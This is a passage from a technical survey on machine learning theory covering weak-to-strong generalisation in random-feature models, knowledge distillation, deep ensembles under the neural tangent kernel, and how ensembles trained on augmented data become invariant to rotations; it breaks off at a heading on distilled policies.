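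Moniri and Hassani show that a student with no labels of its own can beat even a teacher with the best possible ridge penalty if the student's penalty varies between directions in a way that suits the target. For a linear model, varying the penalty in this way is equivalent to changing the kernel.

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a more capable student outperforms the weaker teacher that labelled its data. The term comes from experiments in which the language model GPT-4 learned from labels produced by the much weaker GPT-2. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect does not require language models. Its teacher and student are both random-feature models, in which only the outgoing weights are trained. The teacher has few hidden units and the student has very many.

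A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Let the teacher fit the target function f* on unlimited data, so that its only errors come from its limited width. Its function is then the projection of f* onto the functions that its hidden units can express. Scale f* to have a mean square of 1, and let ε be the teacher's mean squared error. By Pythagoras, the teacher's function consists of two parts:

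(1 − ε) f* + an error perpendicular to f*, with mean square ε − ε²

A student that learned only the first part would fall short of the target by εf*, so its mean squared error would be ε². If the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's could be 0.0001.

Early stopping can separate f* from the teacher's errors. A very wide student learns the eigenfunctions of its kernel in decreasing order of eigenvalue. If f* is an eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue, and the teacher's errors lie mostly along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, the student learns f* well before it learns the errors. If it trains to convergence, it also learns the errors and matches the teacher. The student cannot do better than ε², because gradient flow from a zero output never makes any component larger than it is in the teacher.

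Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed that stopping training at a suitable time reduces the student's error to the order of ε², where ε is the teacher's error. They studied ReLU units and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. For a linear target and a teacher with d² hidden units, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². Ignoring logarithms, the student needs a time of order d² to learn linear patterns and d³ to learn quadratic ones, which leaves a wide interval in which to stop. A target that mixes patterns of different degrees can require incompatible stopping times, which may reduce the gain. The ReLU result assumes, without proof, that the random features behave like Gaussian variables, but simulations in the paper closely match the formulas.

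In both of these analyses, the teacher has unlimited data and a fixed, insufficient width. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains both models on finite samples with a ridge penalty and lets the teacher's width vary. As the number of labels, n, grows, the errors of the best teacher and the best student then shrink at the same rate. That rate is n^(−2/3) if the kth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k² and the target's label cost is on the border between finite and infinite.

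The student can still improve on the rate of a badly tuned teacher. A teacher whose penalty is too small fits so much noise that its error may stop falling, however many labels it receives. In the same example, a student reaches the rate n^(−2/3) if it has a suitable penalty and width, and at least as many new inputs as the teacher had labels. Wu and colleagues prove that a student can always improve the rate when noise dominates the teacher's error. When excessive smoothing dominates, the student can improve the rate only in some settings.

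How much a student can improve on a very weak teacher depends on how error is measured. If the teacher's squared error is ε = 0.99, the student's can't fall below 0.98, which is hardly better than always predicting zero. In classification, only the sign of the output matters, and the part of the teacher's function along the target, 0.01f*, has the right sign everywhere. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that, in a simplified Gaussian model, a student can learn to classify correctly from labels that are close to random guesses. Under other settings of the same model, the student also does no better than random guessing.

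### A teacher that knows more than the labels

A student may benefit from a teacher trained on more data without matching that teacher's accuracy. In kernel regression, the benefit can come from cleaner targets. In the earlier case with 20 training examples and a kernel with ten large eigenvalues, the spectral formula predicts an error of 0.019 for an easy target without noise. Label noise of variance 0.1 raises the error, measured against the noiseless target, to 0.10. A teacher that had averaged out the noise over a much larger sample would bring the student's error back to about 0.019, but the teacher's own error would be lower.

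This benefit requires the teacher's outputs on the student's inputs to differ from the labels there. If the student's examples come from the teacher's training set, and the teacher fits them exactly under squared loss, the student receives the original noisy labels, whatever else the teacher has learned. This problem did not arise when Lanzillotta and colleagues gave students a fraction of the teacher's data, because their teachers were classifiers that passed on soft labels. Distillation helped most with a tenth of CIFAR-100. There, softening the labels evenly across all the wrong classes, without a teacher, added only 0.4 percentage points, so the gain from distillation came from what the teacher had learned and not from softness alone.

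Lanzillotta and colleagues also tried teachers that had learned general visual features from ImageNet-21k, a large image collection, and retrained only their last layer for each new task. On car photographs, the distilled student reached 74% accuracy and the teacher 55%. But a student trained on the labels reached 70%, so most of the distilled student's lead over the teacher came from training all its layers on the new task. On flower photographs, with only 1,020 training images, the teacher reached 87%, the distilled student 41% and the label-trained student 36%. On the largest task, with 75,750 food photographs, the distilled student reached 75% and the teacher 71%, but the label-trained student reached 82%.

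## What averaging does for infinitely wide networks

Infinitely wide networks trained on the same data differ only in the part of their random initial outputs that remains after training. Any advantage a deep ensemble has over a single member must therefore come from averaging these remaining parts.

### What remains of the initial function

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the output of a fully trained, infinitely wide network as a sum:

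f(x) = μ(x) + γ(x)

μ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ y

γ(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ f₀(X)

The mean μ is the kernel regression prediction. The last term of the remainder γ is the kernel regression prediction of f₀(x) with the initial outputs on the training inputs as labels. So γ is the part of the initial function that kernel regression cannot recover from the function's values on the training inputs. It is zero at every training input and tends to be large at inputs unlike any of them.

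In the two-point example, training reduces the variance at the input halfway between the two training inputs from 0.5 to 0.0155. At the input pointing in the opposite direction, the variance rises slightly, from 0.5 to 0.504, because the corrections at the training inputs also change the network's output at this input.

### The error of an average

Let f*(x) be the true value at a new input. The average of N independently initialised networks is

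f̄(x) = μ(x) + (1/N) × (γ₁(x) + … + γ_N(x))

Squaring f̄(x) − f*(x) gives three kinds of term. The square of μ(x) − f*(x) is the same for every draw of the initial weights. The products of μ(x) − f*(x) with a remainder average to zero, because each remainder has mean zero. Products of two different remainders also average to zero, because the networks are independent. That leaves N squared remainders, each with mean Σ(x, x) and divided by N²:

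expected squared error = (μ(x) − f*(x))² + Σ(x, x)/N

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance of the average. Taking the mean over new inputs gives the same formula for the risk.

Suppose the squared bias is 0.04 and the initialisation variance is 0.06. One network then has an expected error of 0.10, an average of five has 0.052, and an average of ten has 0.046. Adding more networks cannot reduce the error below the squared bias of 0.04. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes five members as a common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that. The formula fits this practice, since the first five members remove 80% of the variance and the next five only another 10%.

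Averaging cannot change μ. "Bias" here covers every error the members share, including errors from a small or noisy training set, since they all train on the same examples. If the kernel is a poor match for the task, averaging infinitely many networks does not remove the resulting error. In the earlier example of two points on a line, where the true value at x = 1 was 10 and one kernel predicted 8, an ensemble with that mean would have a squared error of at least 4, however many members it had.

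Averaging can make classification less accurate, because it makes the output more likely to have the same sign as its mean μ, even when that sign is wrong. Suppose the outputs at some input have a standard deviation of 0.12 and the positive class is correct. If μ is 0.1, a single network is right with probability 80% and the average of ten with probability 99.6%. If μ is −0.1, those probabilities fall to 20% and 0.4%.

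### A network that starts at zero

Every term in the formula for Σ contains K, the covariance of the untrained outputs. If a network outputs zero for every input at initialisation, K and therefore Σ are zero, but the tangent kernel Θ need not change.

There are two simple ways to build such a network. One is to subtract the network's initial output from its current output throughout training. The subtracted function does not depend on the trainable parameters, so the gradients stay the same. The other is to include every hidden unit twice, with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. The two copies cancel in the output but contribute equal terms to Θ, so its infinite-width limit stays the same.

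At infinite width, a centred network of either kind outputs exactly μ_t(x) at every training time t, so it gives the same output as an ensemble of infinitely many standard networks. In the numerical example, a single centred network reaches the error of 0.04.

In this limit, averaging helps only by removing noise from the random initialisation, since no member learns anything from the data that the others miss. A theorem that concerns only the mean prediction of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks also holds for one centred network, so it cannot show that an ensemble is necessary.

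### Separating the sources of variance

At finite width, networks also differ because each has its own random kernel. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, compared three kinds of ensemble to separate this kernel noise from the noise in the initial function:

- Standard ensembles contain both kinds of noise.
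- Centred ensembles subtract each member's initial function, which leaves only the kernel noise.
- Shared-kernel ensembles start every member from the same weights, but replace its initial function with that of a different untrained network. Only the noise in the initial function remains. For linearised networks, Kobayashi and colleagues instead gave every member the average kernel.

The table gives the variance of the predictions and the accuracy of the ensemble on test images.

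| Networks and training data | Standard | Centred | Shared kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 linearised convolutional networks, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.400; 36.4% | 0.106; 37.2% | 1.277; 30.9% |
| 5 convolutional networks, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.03; 62.7% | 0.01; 57.0% | 0.19; 58.8% |
| 5 fully connected networks, 50,000 MNIST images | 0.08; 95.7% | 0.01; 94.4% | 0.22; 97.5% |

Centring removed between two thirds and seven eighths of the variance, so most of the disagreement in these networks came from the initial function. The shared-kernel ensembles varied more than the standard ones, so the variances from the initial function and the kernel do not simply add up. A network's initial function and its kernel come from the same weights, and training probably cancels a network's own initial function more completely than one from another network. Kobayashi and colleagues include a covariance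 term for such dependence, but they derive it only by assuming that the two noises are uncorrelated.

The accuracies are harder to reconcile with the infinite-width account. If the initial function were only noise, centring should never make an ensemble less accurate. But with the full training sets, the centred ensembles were 5.7 and 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the standard ones. When training stops may explain some of this gap. Kobayashi and colleagues trained the larger linearised ensembles until the training error fell below 0.01. A network with a random initial function starts with larger errors, so it takes longer to reach that threshold, and by then the ensemble's mean fits the labels more closely. The results for linearised networks trained on all of MNIST are consistent with this explanation. Accuracy was 94.4% for centred ensembles, 96.5% for standard ones and 97.8%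 for those with a shared kernel, the same order as their variances.

The difference disappeared for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained with cross-entropy on photographs of clothing, where all three kinds of ensemble reached 93.1–93.2%. These figures are for ensembles, so they do not directly test the stronger prediction that one centred network matches a standard ensemble.

Kobayashi and colleagues mainly wanted to use variance to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They measured the probability that an unfamiliar image produces more disagreement than a familiar one. For the MNIST networks in the table, with clothing as the unfamiliar images, this was 0.974 for the standard ensemble, 0.924 for the centred one and 0.988 for the one with a shared kernel. For a large residual network trained on CIFAR-10, centring instead improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets. The noise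 that averaging removes from the prediction can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs, but how much it helps depends on the network and the data.

### Averages and Bayesian posteriors

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over functions, and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior, whose spread measures the remaining uncertainty. For infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, the disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble can be read as this spread only if K is a multiple of Θ. Many people read it that way because a deep ensemble resembles a handful of samples from a posterior.

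He and colleagues trace the mismatch to the layers before the last. Training updates the function as if its prior covariance were Θ, but the untrained outputs have covariance K, which is only the last layer's contribution to Θ. To correct this, they add a random function with covariance Θ − K to each member's output and keep it fixed during training. For each member, they construct this function by drawing a second set of random weights, setting those of the last layer to zero, and taking the inner product of the result with the initial gradient ∇f₀(x).

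The untrained output then has covariance Θ, and at infinite width each trained network is an exact sample from a Gaussian process posterior with prior covariance Θ and noiseless labels. Its mean is still μ(x), while its variance is

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

At the midpoint of the two-point example, the modified variance is 0.118, compared with 0.0155 for a standard ensemble. He et al. proved that the modified variance is never smaller than the standard one.

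An infinite standard ensemble therefore has the mean of a Bayesian posterior but not its spread. Centring reduces the spread, or disagreement among members, to zero, and the added function increases it. Neither changes μ, so neither affects the accuracy of the infinite ensemble's mean. For prediction alone, extra spread is a disadvantage because it makes the average of a finite ensemble more variable. With ten members, the variance of the average at the midpoint is about 0.012 with the added function and 0.0016 without it.

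The benefit is more cautious predictions on unfamiliar data. He and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and tested them on a mixture of digits and NotMNIST, a set of letter images, counting every answer on a letter as an error. Among predictions made with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles' error rate was more than 15% lower than the standard ensembles'. On digits alone, their error was about 0.2% higher. When they trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the corresponding comparison showed no clear difference.

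In a regression on flight delays, the modified ensembles did slightly worse on flights soon after the training period and better on later ones, when conditions had changed. He et al. do not claim that more cautious predictions are always better, because no real model matches the process that generated its data.

### Many networks or one larger network

Adding members takes memory and computation that could be used for a larger network. In the infinite-width limit, the members don't need separate weights. Velikanov, Kail and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded Ensembles*, studied ensembles whose members share most of their weights. Suppose all members have the same hidden units and outgoing weights, but each multiplies the units' outputs by its own random signs. Across a very wide layer, the products of two members' signs average to zero. Their initial functions are then independent, and training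 one member does not affect another. Velikanov and colleagues proved that such an ensemble behaves like an ensemble of separate networks. At finite width, the members interfere with one another. In experiments on CIFAR-100, the number of members that gave the highest accuracy rose with the width.

Theorists use random-feature models to compare ensembles and single networks of the same finite size. In these models, the fitted outgoing weights do not depend on a random initial function, so the ensemble members differ only in their random features.

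With Gaussian features, more features than examples (m > n + 1) and an exact fit to the labels, the variance at x has a simple formula, which Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, derive:

variance = V(x) × yᵀK⁻¹y / (m − n − 1)

Here V(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with prior covariance K. The mean over random features is the infinite-width kernel prediction, whatever the value of m, so only the variance distinguishes an ensemble from a larger model. For 1,000 examples, the variance of ten averaged models compares with that of one model ten times as wide as follows:

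| Features per member | Ensemble's variance relative to the single model's |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.9 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 |

The single model always has the lower variance, but the difference is small if each member has many more features than there are examples.

Dern and colleagues state that the mean equals the infinite-width prediction for a much broader class of features too. A small example shows that this can only be approximately true. Suppose there is one training example with label 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 1 on both the training input and the new input, or 2 on the training input and 0 on the new one. The infinite-width prediction is 0.5/2.5 = 0.20. A model with two features predicts 1, 0.2 or 0, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so an infinite ensemble of such models predicts 0.35. With 200 features per model, the ensemble predicts 0.201, so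 the claim still holds in practice for wide models. In one of Dern and colleagues' experiments, the average of 10,000 ReLU models trained on six points was indistinguishable by eye from the infinite-width model.

They also trained ordinary networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices. Ensembles of networks with three layers of 256 units had about the same test error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. Since the ensemble's mean prediction is close to the infinite-width prediction, they interpret the ensemble's variance as the expected squared change in one member's prediction if that member were made much wider. This variance is proportional to a Bayesian posterior variance only when the features are Gaussian. With ReLU features, the two variances differed substantially across the input range.

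A penalty on the weights makes the comparison less favourable to ensembles. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) fix the total number of features and choose the best ridge penalty for each way of dividing them among models. Under a Gaussian approximation to the features, they prove that using more models, each with fewer features, always raises the risk. This is because, when the penalty is adjusted to hold the bias constant, enlarging the models reduces variance faster than adding more of them.

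How much an ensemble loses depends on the number of features per member. When each member has many more features than there are training examples, the leading terms of the error depend only on the total number of features. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 1,024 features in total, error rose noticeably only when the number of features per member fell to about the number of training examples or below. Ensembles also came close to the best error over a wider range of penalties, which helps when careful tuning isn't possible.

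When there are far fewer features than examples, dividing the features among ensemble members raises the error considerably compared with putting them all in one model. Ruben and colleagues' formula, applied to the eigenvalues and labels of the CIFAR-10 task, predicts that a single model's error falls as the total number of features to the power −0.10, so a thousand times as many features would halve it. If the number of members and the size of each both grow as the square root of the total, the same increase lowers the error by only about 30%. Adding members of a fixed size eventually brings no improvement, because it doesn't change the bias.

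A deep ensemble can beat a single network of the same total size without any feature learning, if the single network still has noise from its initial function. Ruben and colleagues overlook this noise when they infer that feature learning must explain any such advantage because networks without it reduce to kernel methods. The variance of a random-feature model shrinks as the model widens, but the variance Σ of a standard network in the kernel regime does not. With a squared bias of 0.04 and Σ = 0.06, an ensemble of ten very wide networks has an error of 0.046, while one network ten times as wide still has an error of 0.10. Centring the large network lowers its error to 0.04, which is below the ensemble's.

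Experiments with real language models have given mixed results on whether an ensemble beats a single model of the same total size. Using limited text and tuned regularisation, Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of two models with 300 million parameters each beat one model with 600 million. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared single models with pairs and triples of the same total size, and most of the ensembles had higher loss. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew. In the public model families they studied, the loss that a better model could still remove scaled as the parameter count to a power between −0.19 and −0.31, while the gain from averaging fell more slowly, with powers between −0.12 and −0.20.

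If both trends continue, ensembles will overtake single models at some size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues already observed crossovers on specialised text such as chess games and music notation, where the models disagreed more. But random-feature theory with a tuned penalty predicts no crossover at any size.

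## Ensembles and symmetry in the data

Rotating a photograph of a tissue sample by 90 degrees does not change the tissue, so a classifier should give both images the same label. A network can learn this for its training images if it is trained on them in both positions. On a new image, its output still contains γ, the remainder of its random initial function, which generally changes when the image is rotated. Averaging over initialisations removes γ and the asymmetry it causes.

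### Groups and augmentation

The rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group because doing two in a row gives a rotation in the set, and the set contains the inverse of each one. They are a subgroup of the larger group of rotations by any angle. A function f is invariant under a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every input x, where gx is x transformed by g. Some tasks require equivariance instead, where the output transforms along with the input. For example, if a network outlines a tumour in an image, the outline should rotate with the image.

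Engineers can build a symmetry into the architecture with specially designed layers, or they can use data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. Full augmentation includes every transformed copy, so four rotations turn 128 examples into 512. A network trained on augmented data is usually only approximately invariant, particularly on inputs unlike its training data.

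### Why the average is invariant

Gerken and Kessel proved that full augmentation under a finite group makes an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks exactly invariant. For fully connected networks trained with squared loss, the proof has three steps:

1. The kernel does not change when both inputs are transformed. A quarter turn only rearranges pixels, so (gx)·(gx′) = x·x′. The recursion for Θ and K starts from this inner product, and each layer's kernels depend only on the previous layer's. Therefore Θ(gx, gx′) = Θ(x, x′), or equivalently Θ(gx, x′) = Θ(x, g⁻¹x′).
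2. Transforming every input in a fully augmented training set gives the same inputs in a different order. If Π is the matrix that reorders them, the first step implies that ΠΘ = ΘΠ. It follows that Π also commutes with Θ⁻¹ and exp(−ηΘt).
3. The reordering passes through the prediction formula until it reaches the labels:

μ_t(gx) = Θ(x, X) Π Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηΘt)) y = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηΘt)) Πy = μ_t(x)

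The last equality holds because an example and its copies have the same label, so Πy = y. The argument works for any t and any x, even an x unlike the training data. Gerken and Kessel extend it to equivariance and to convolutional and graph networks. They also show that Σ_t(gx, gx′) = Σ_t(x, x′), so the members' outputs have the same distribution at gx as at x, although a single member usually gives different outputs at the two points.

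In the two-point example, suppose the second training input is the mirror image of the first and both have the label 1. A new input of length 1, at an angle of 20° to the first training input and 77.5° to the second, has kernel values of 0.89 and 0.28 with them. Its mirror image has the same values in reverse order. Both kernel weights are 2/3 at the end of training, so the mean prediction is 0.78 at both the new input and its mirror image. An ensemble trained without the mirror copy would predict 0.89 at the new input and 0.28 at its mirror image. With the copy, a single network's outputs at these two inputs still differ by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.21.

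*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (Misof, Kessel and Gerken, 2024) shows that averaging the kernel over the group gives the same mean prediction as augmentation. In the example, the averaged kernel is 0.75 between the first training input and itself, and 0.58 between that input and the new one. Training on the first example alone then gives 0.58/0.75 = 0.78 again. The paper also shows that the mean prediction of ordinary networks trained on augmented data matches that of group convolutional networks, which have the symmetry built in.

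An invariant ensemble can still be inaccurate, because it can make the same wrong prediction for an image in all four positions. Like any result about the mean μ_t, the theorem also holds for a single centred network of infinite width.

### How many members it takes

At infinite width, the average of N members is normally distributed around μ_t(x) with variance Σ_t(x, x)/N. Gerken and Kessel derive from this that the average stays within a tolerance τ of the mean with probability at least 1 − δ if

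N > (2Σ_t(x, x)/τ²) ln(1/(√π δ))

With the initialisation variance of 0.06 from the previous section, a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, the first factor is 48 and the logarithm is 2.42, so the ensemble needs 117 members. Halving the tolerance raises this to 466, whereas cutting the failure probability to 0.005 raises it only to 227. With the common choice of five members, the average would differ from the mean by more than 0.05 about 65% of the time.

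The formula gives somewhat more members than needed here. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean with probability 95%, so 93 members are enough. For large failure probabilities δ, the formula gives too few. Its proof assumes that the tolerance is at least √2 times the standard deviation of the average, which the formula guarantees only for δ below about 0.21. At δ = 0.5, it gives about half as many members as necessary.

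It also covers only one input at a time. Keeping the outputs at all four rotations of an image within 0.05 of their common mean, with a total failure probability of 0.05, takes 183 members if each rotation is allowed a failure probability of 0.0125. Any two of the four outputs then differ by at most 0.1.

For a group this small, running one network on all four rotated copies of the input and averaging its outputs gives exact invariance with less computation than an ensemble. Gerken and Kessel point out that the computation this method requires grows with the size of the group, whereas an ensemble's depends on the number of members. The ensemble also provides an estimate of uncertainty.

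### Rotations missing from the training data

No finite training set contains a copy of an image at every angle. Suppose the data cover only a finite subgroup B of the full group G. The coverage gap is the distance from the worst-served transformation in G to the nearest one in B:

κ = max over g in G of min over h in B of ‖g − h‖

where ‖g − h‖ is the largest distance between gx and hx for any x of length 1. Two rotations of the plane that differ by an angle φ send such a point to places 2 sin(φ/2) apart. With k evenly spaced rotations, the worst-served rotation lies halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/k from each, so

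κ = 2 sin(π/2k)

This is 1.41 for k = 2, 0.77 for k = 4 and 0.39 for k = 8. For larger k it is close to π/k.

Gerken and Kessel prove that, for every g in G,

|μ_t(x) − μ_t(gx)| ≤ κ C(x)

The constant C(x) is the product of three quantities: a limit on how steeply the kernel can change, the square root of the sum of the training inputs' squared lengths, and the length of the kernel weight vector Θ⁻¹(I − exp(−ηΘt))y. The proof replaces g with the nearest h in B, under which the prediction is exactly invariant. This moves a training input x_i by at most κ|x_i|, so the kernel values change by at most an amount proportional to κ. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, combine this kind of bound with a limit on how far a single network's output lies from the infinite ensemble's to study agents trained on 90° rotations and tested on all rotations.

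A small case shows how loose the bound can be. Let the training data be one point of length 1 in the plane, with label 1, and its copies under k rotations. After full training, the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel predicts 1 at each copy and less in between. The bound in the table uses the kernel's steepest slope, which is 0.66. (Gerken and Kessel assume that the parameter gradients vary smoothly with the input, which excludes ReLU, but the argument works here because the limiting kernel has no jumps.)

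| Rotations in training | κ | Bound on the change | Actual largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.87 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

Each time k doubles, the actual change shrinks by a factor of about five. The bound falls more slowly than κ because C(x) rises from 1.3 to 2.1 as the training set grows.

The values of κ in the table apply to points in a plane, not to rotated images. For example, a pattern of 16 light and 16 dark spokes around a centre is unchanged by each of 16 evenly spaced rotations, but a turn of 11.25° swaps light and dark. If x is the pattern with its average brightness subtracted, that turn sends x to −x, so κ takes its largest possible value, 2, for k = 16. The same argument with fewer spokes gives κ = 2 for k = 4 and k = 8. For images, the guarantee therefore need not improve when k goes from 4 to 16. Predictions can still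 improve, because most real images contain little such fine angular detail.

### Experiments with finite networks

The cleanest test used the Ising model, a model of magnetism in which each site of a grid has a spin of +1 or −1. Gerken and Kessel trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. They trained on 128 configurations with all their rotations, and built ensembles of 100 to 10,000 networks. To get inputs far from the training data, they replaced the spins with random numbers of typical size 20. The outputs of individual networks varied over the four rotations by about 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks.

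Averaging 10,000 independent deviations should shrink them by a factor of 100, from 82% to 0.82%. The finite number of ensemble members can therefore explain nearly all the remaining deviation, without any appreciable error from finite width.

The image classification experiment used convolutional networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 4, 8 or 16 rotations of each picture. The score was the number of rotated copies of a handwritten digit, a type of image not in the training data, that received the same class as the unrotated digit. This count includes the unrotated copy, so the lowest possible score is 1.

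| Method | Out of 4 | Out of 8 | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, augmented data | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Single network, augmented data | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Architecture with built-in symmetry | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Network that first turns the image to a standard position | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

The two methods designed for exact invariance achieve it only for quarter turns. Other rotations require interpolation between pixels, which slightly changes the image. Interpolation also breaks the first step of the infinite-width proof, because it does not preserve inner products exactly. Although the guarantee for images is weak, ensembles trained with 16 rotations predicted the same class for more than 90% of rotations by arbitrary angles.

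The histology experiment used 10,000 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and individual networks reached about 96% validation accuracy. Gerken and Kessel needed unfamiliar inputs that did not all receive the same class, so they optimised synthetic images until the untrained ensemble classified them confidently. On these images, even an ensemble of five was more invariant than its typical member, and an ensemble of 20 improved on its members by more. In a separate test of equivariance, networks learned the cross product of two three-dimensional vectors, which rotates with them. The ensembles were about ten times as equivariant as their members, although the training data contained only ten randomly chosen rotations.

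### Exact invariance at any width

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024) later proved, in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, that the infinite ensemble is exactly equivariant at any width and training time, which makes the success of finite networks less surprising.

Their argument uses the weights instead of the kernel. In a fully connected network, a hidden unit with incoming weights u responds to a rotated input according to u·(gx) = (g⁻¹u)·x, so rotating the input has the same effect as rotating all the first-layer weights the other way. Each network therefore has a counterpart with rotated weights. A normal distribution makes the two equally likely at initialisation, and they have the same loss on fully augmented data. Gradient descent preserves the rotation between their weights, so throughout training the first network's output at gx equals its counterpart's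 output at x. Since the two remain equally likely, the average output over all networks is the same at gx and x.

The general theorem requires the following:

- The initial weights have a distribution that the transformations leave unchanged.
- The architecture permits the transformed version of any weights that it permits.
- The activation functions commute with the transformations of the hidden layers.
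- The loss stays the same when prediction and label transform together.
- The group is compact, which includes every finite group and the group of all rotations, but not unlimited shifts.

The result also applies to stochastic gradient descent with random augmentation if the average includes the randomness of the training batches. This removes a limitation of Gerken and Kessel's proof, which requires the same training set in every epoch. Random angles can also cover the whole rotation group.

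To test the condition on the architecture, Nordenfors and Flinth trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits. Some ensembles used filters whose pattern of permitted positions is unchanged by a quarter turn, and others used lopsided filters. On unfamiliar photographs, the symmetric ensemble gave the same class to 3.89 of four copies on average. The lopsided ensemble scored 3.82 when its initial weights had an invariant distribution and 3.66 when they did not. The condition matters, but violating it mildly does limited harm. With larger filters, which can be more lopsided, the symmetric ensemble scored 3.90 and the lopsided ensemble with invariant initial weights scored 3.76. Ensembles of ten did much worse on unfamiliar images, as expected, since the theorem concerns an infinite average.

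The theorem also gives a version of the coverage bound without the neural tangent kernel. Nordenfors and Flinth note that augmenting with a subgroup B makes the mean predictor f̄ exactly equivariant under B. Suppose the task calls for invariance and f̄ is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant s

|f̄(x) − f̄(x′)| ≤ s|x − x′|

For any g in the full group, let h be the nearest member of B. Since f̄(hx) = f̄(x),

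|f̄(gx) − f̄(x)| = |f̄(gx) − f̄(hx)| ≤ s|gx − hx| ≤ s|x|κ

With s = 0.2, |x| = 1 and eight rotations of the plane, the error is at most 0.08. So an error bound proportional to κ holds at any width and does not depend on a fixed kernel. A fixed kernel adds an explicit constant, which one can calculate from the architecture and the training data without training a network. There is no comparable formula for s at finite width.

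The same is true of the ensemble size. For independent members whose outputs have variance 0.06, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that 480 members are enough to meet the tolerance and failure probability of the earlier example, whatever the distribution of the outputs. In the infinite-width limit the outputs are normal, so 93 members are enough, and the limit also provides a formula for the variance.

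### Averaging along one training run

Training hundreds of networks takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for the same effect in a single training run. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, train a probability distribution over weights and average the outputs of networks sampled from it. Under their assumptions, if the distribution starts out invariant, training on augmented data keeps it invariant. Using T samples adds an error of at most order 1/√T to their squared measure of asymmetry, and this bound does not require infinite width.

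In *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) average the weights that one network passes through late in training. Near a minimum of the loss, random batches keep the weights moving. They model this motion as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion with a pull towards a fixed point, which strengthens with distance from it. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, the motion adds λ/4 to the loss on average, in suitable units. Averaging the weights over a long time T reduces this to 1/(2T), an improvement by a factor of λT/2, so averaging helps most in the directions with the most curvature.

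Some of these directions preserve the network's symmetry and the rest break it. For quarter turns in a wide network of constant width, at least about a quarter of the directions preserve it. If exactly a quarter do, and they contribute almost none of the curvature, then the symmetry-breaking directions have an average curvature 4/3 of the overall average. Averaging then reduces the symmetry-breaking part of the loss by a factor 4/3 as large as the factor for the whole loss, which is the most their theorem can guarantee for this group.

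Experiments with quarter turns measured asymmetry by the divergence between a network's prediction and its average prediction over the rotated copies. Weight averaging reduced this divergence by a factor between 1.14 and 5.09 times the factor by which it reduced the test loss. The largest ratio came from a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.9%, and the share of each image's rotated copies that received the most common prediction rose from 87.9% to 96.1%. On molecular data with three-dimensional rotations, this agreement increased in all nine settings, although accuracy fell in five.

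The large ratios are weaker evidence for the theorem than they seem. The theory concerns loss above its minimum, but test loss includes errors that averaging cannot remove. For the wide residual network, the divergence fell from 0.161 to 0.026, a factor of 6, while the test loss fell only from 1.65 to 1.36. If averaging could not remove 1.3 of that loss, the remainder also fell by a factor of about 6.

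Weight averaging also cannot replace an ensemble in the kernel regime. Huang and colleagues assume that training pulls the weights towards a single symmetric minimum, so that they eventually stop depending on their initial values. In a very wide network this dependence persists, because gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients of the training examples. The weights late in training all share the same remainder γ, and averaging them does not remove it. In the mirror-image example, the difference between the averaged network's two outputs would still have a standard deviation of 0.21, whereas averaging the outputs of ten independently initialised networks would reduce it to 0.07.

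## A performance bound for ensembles of distilled policies

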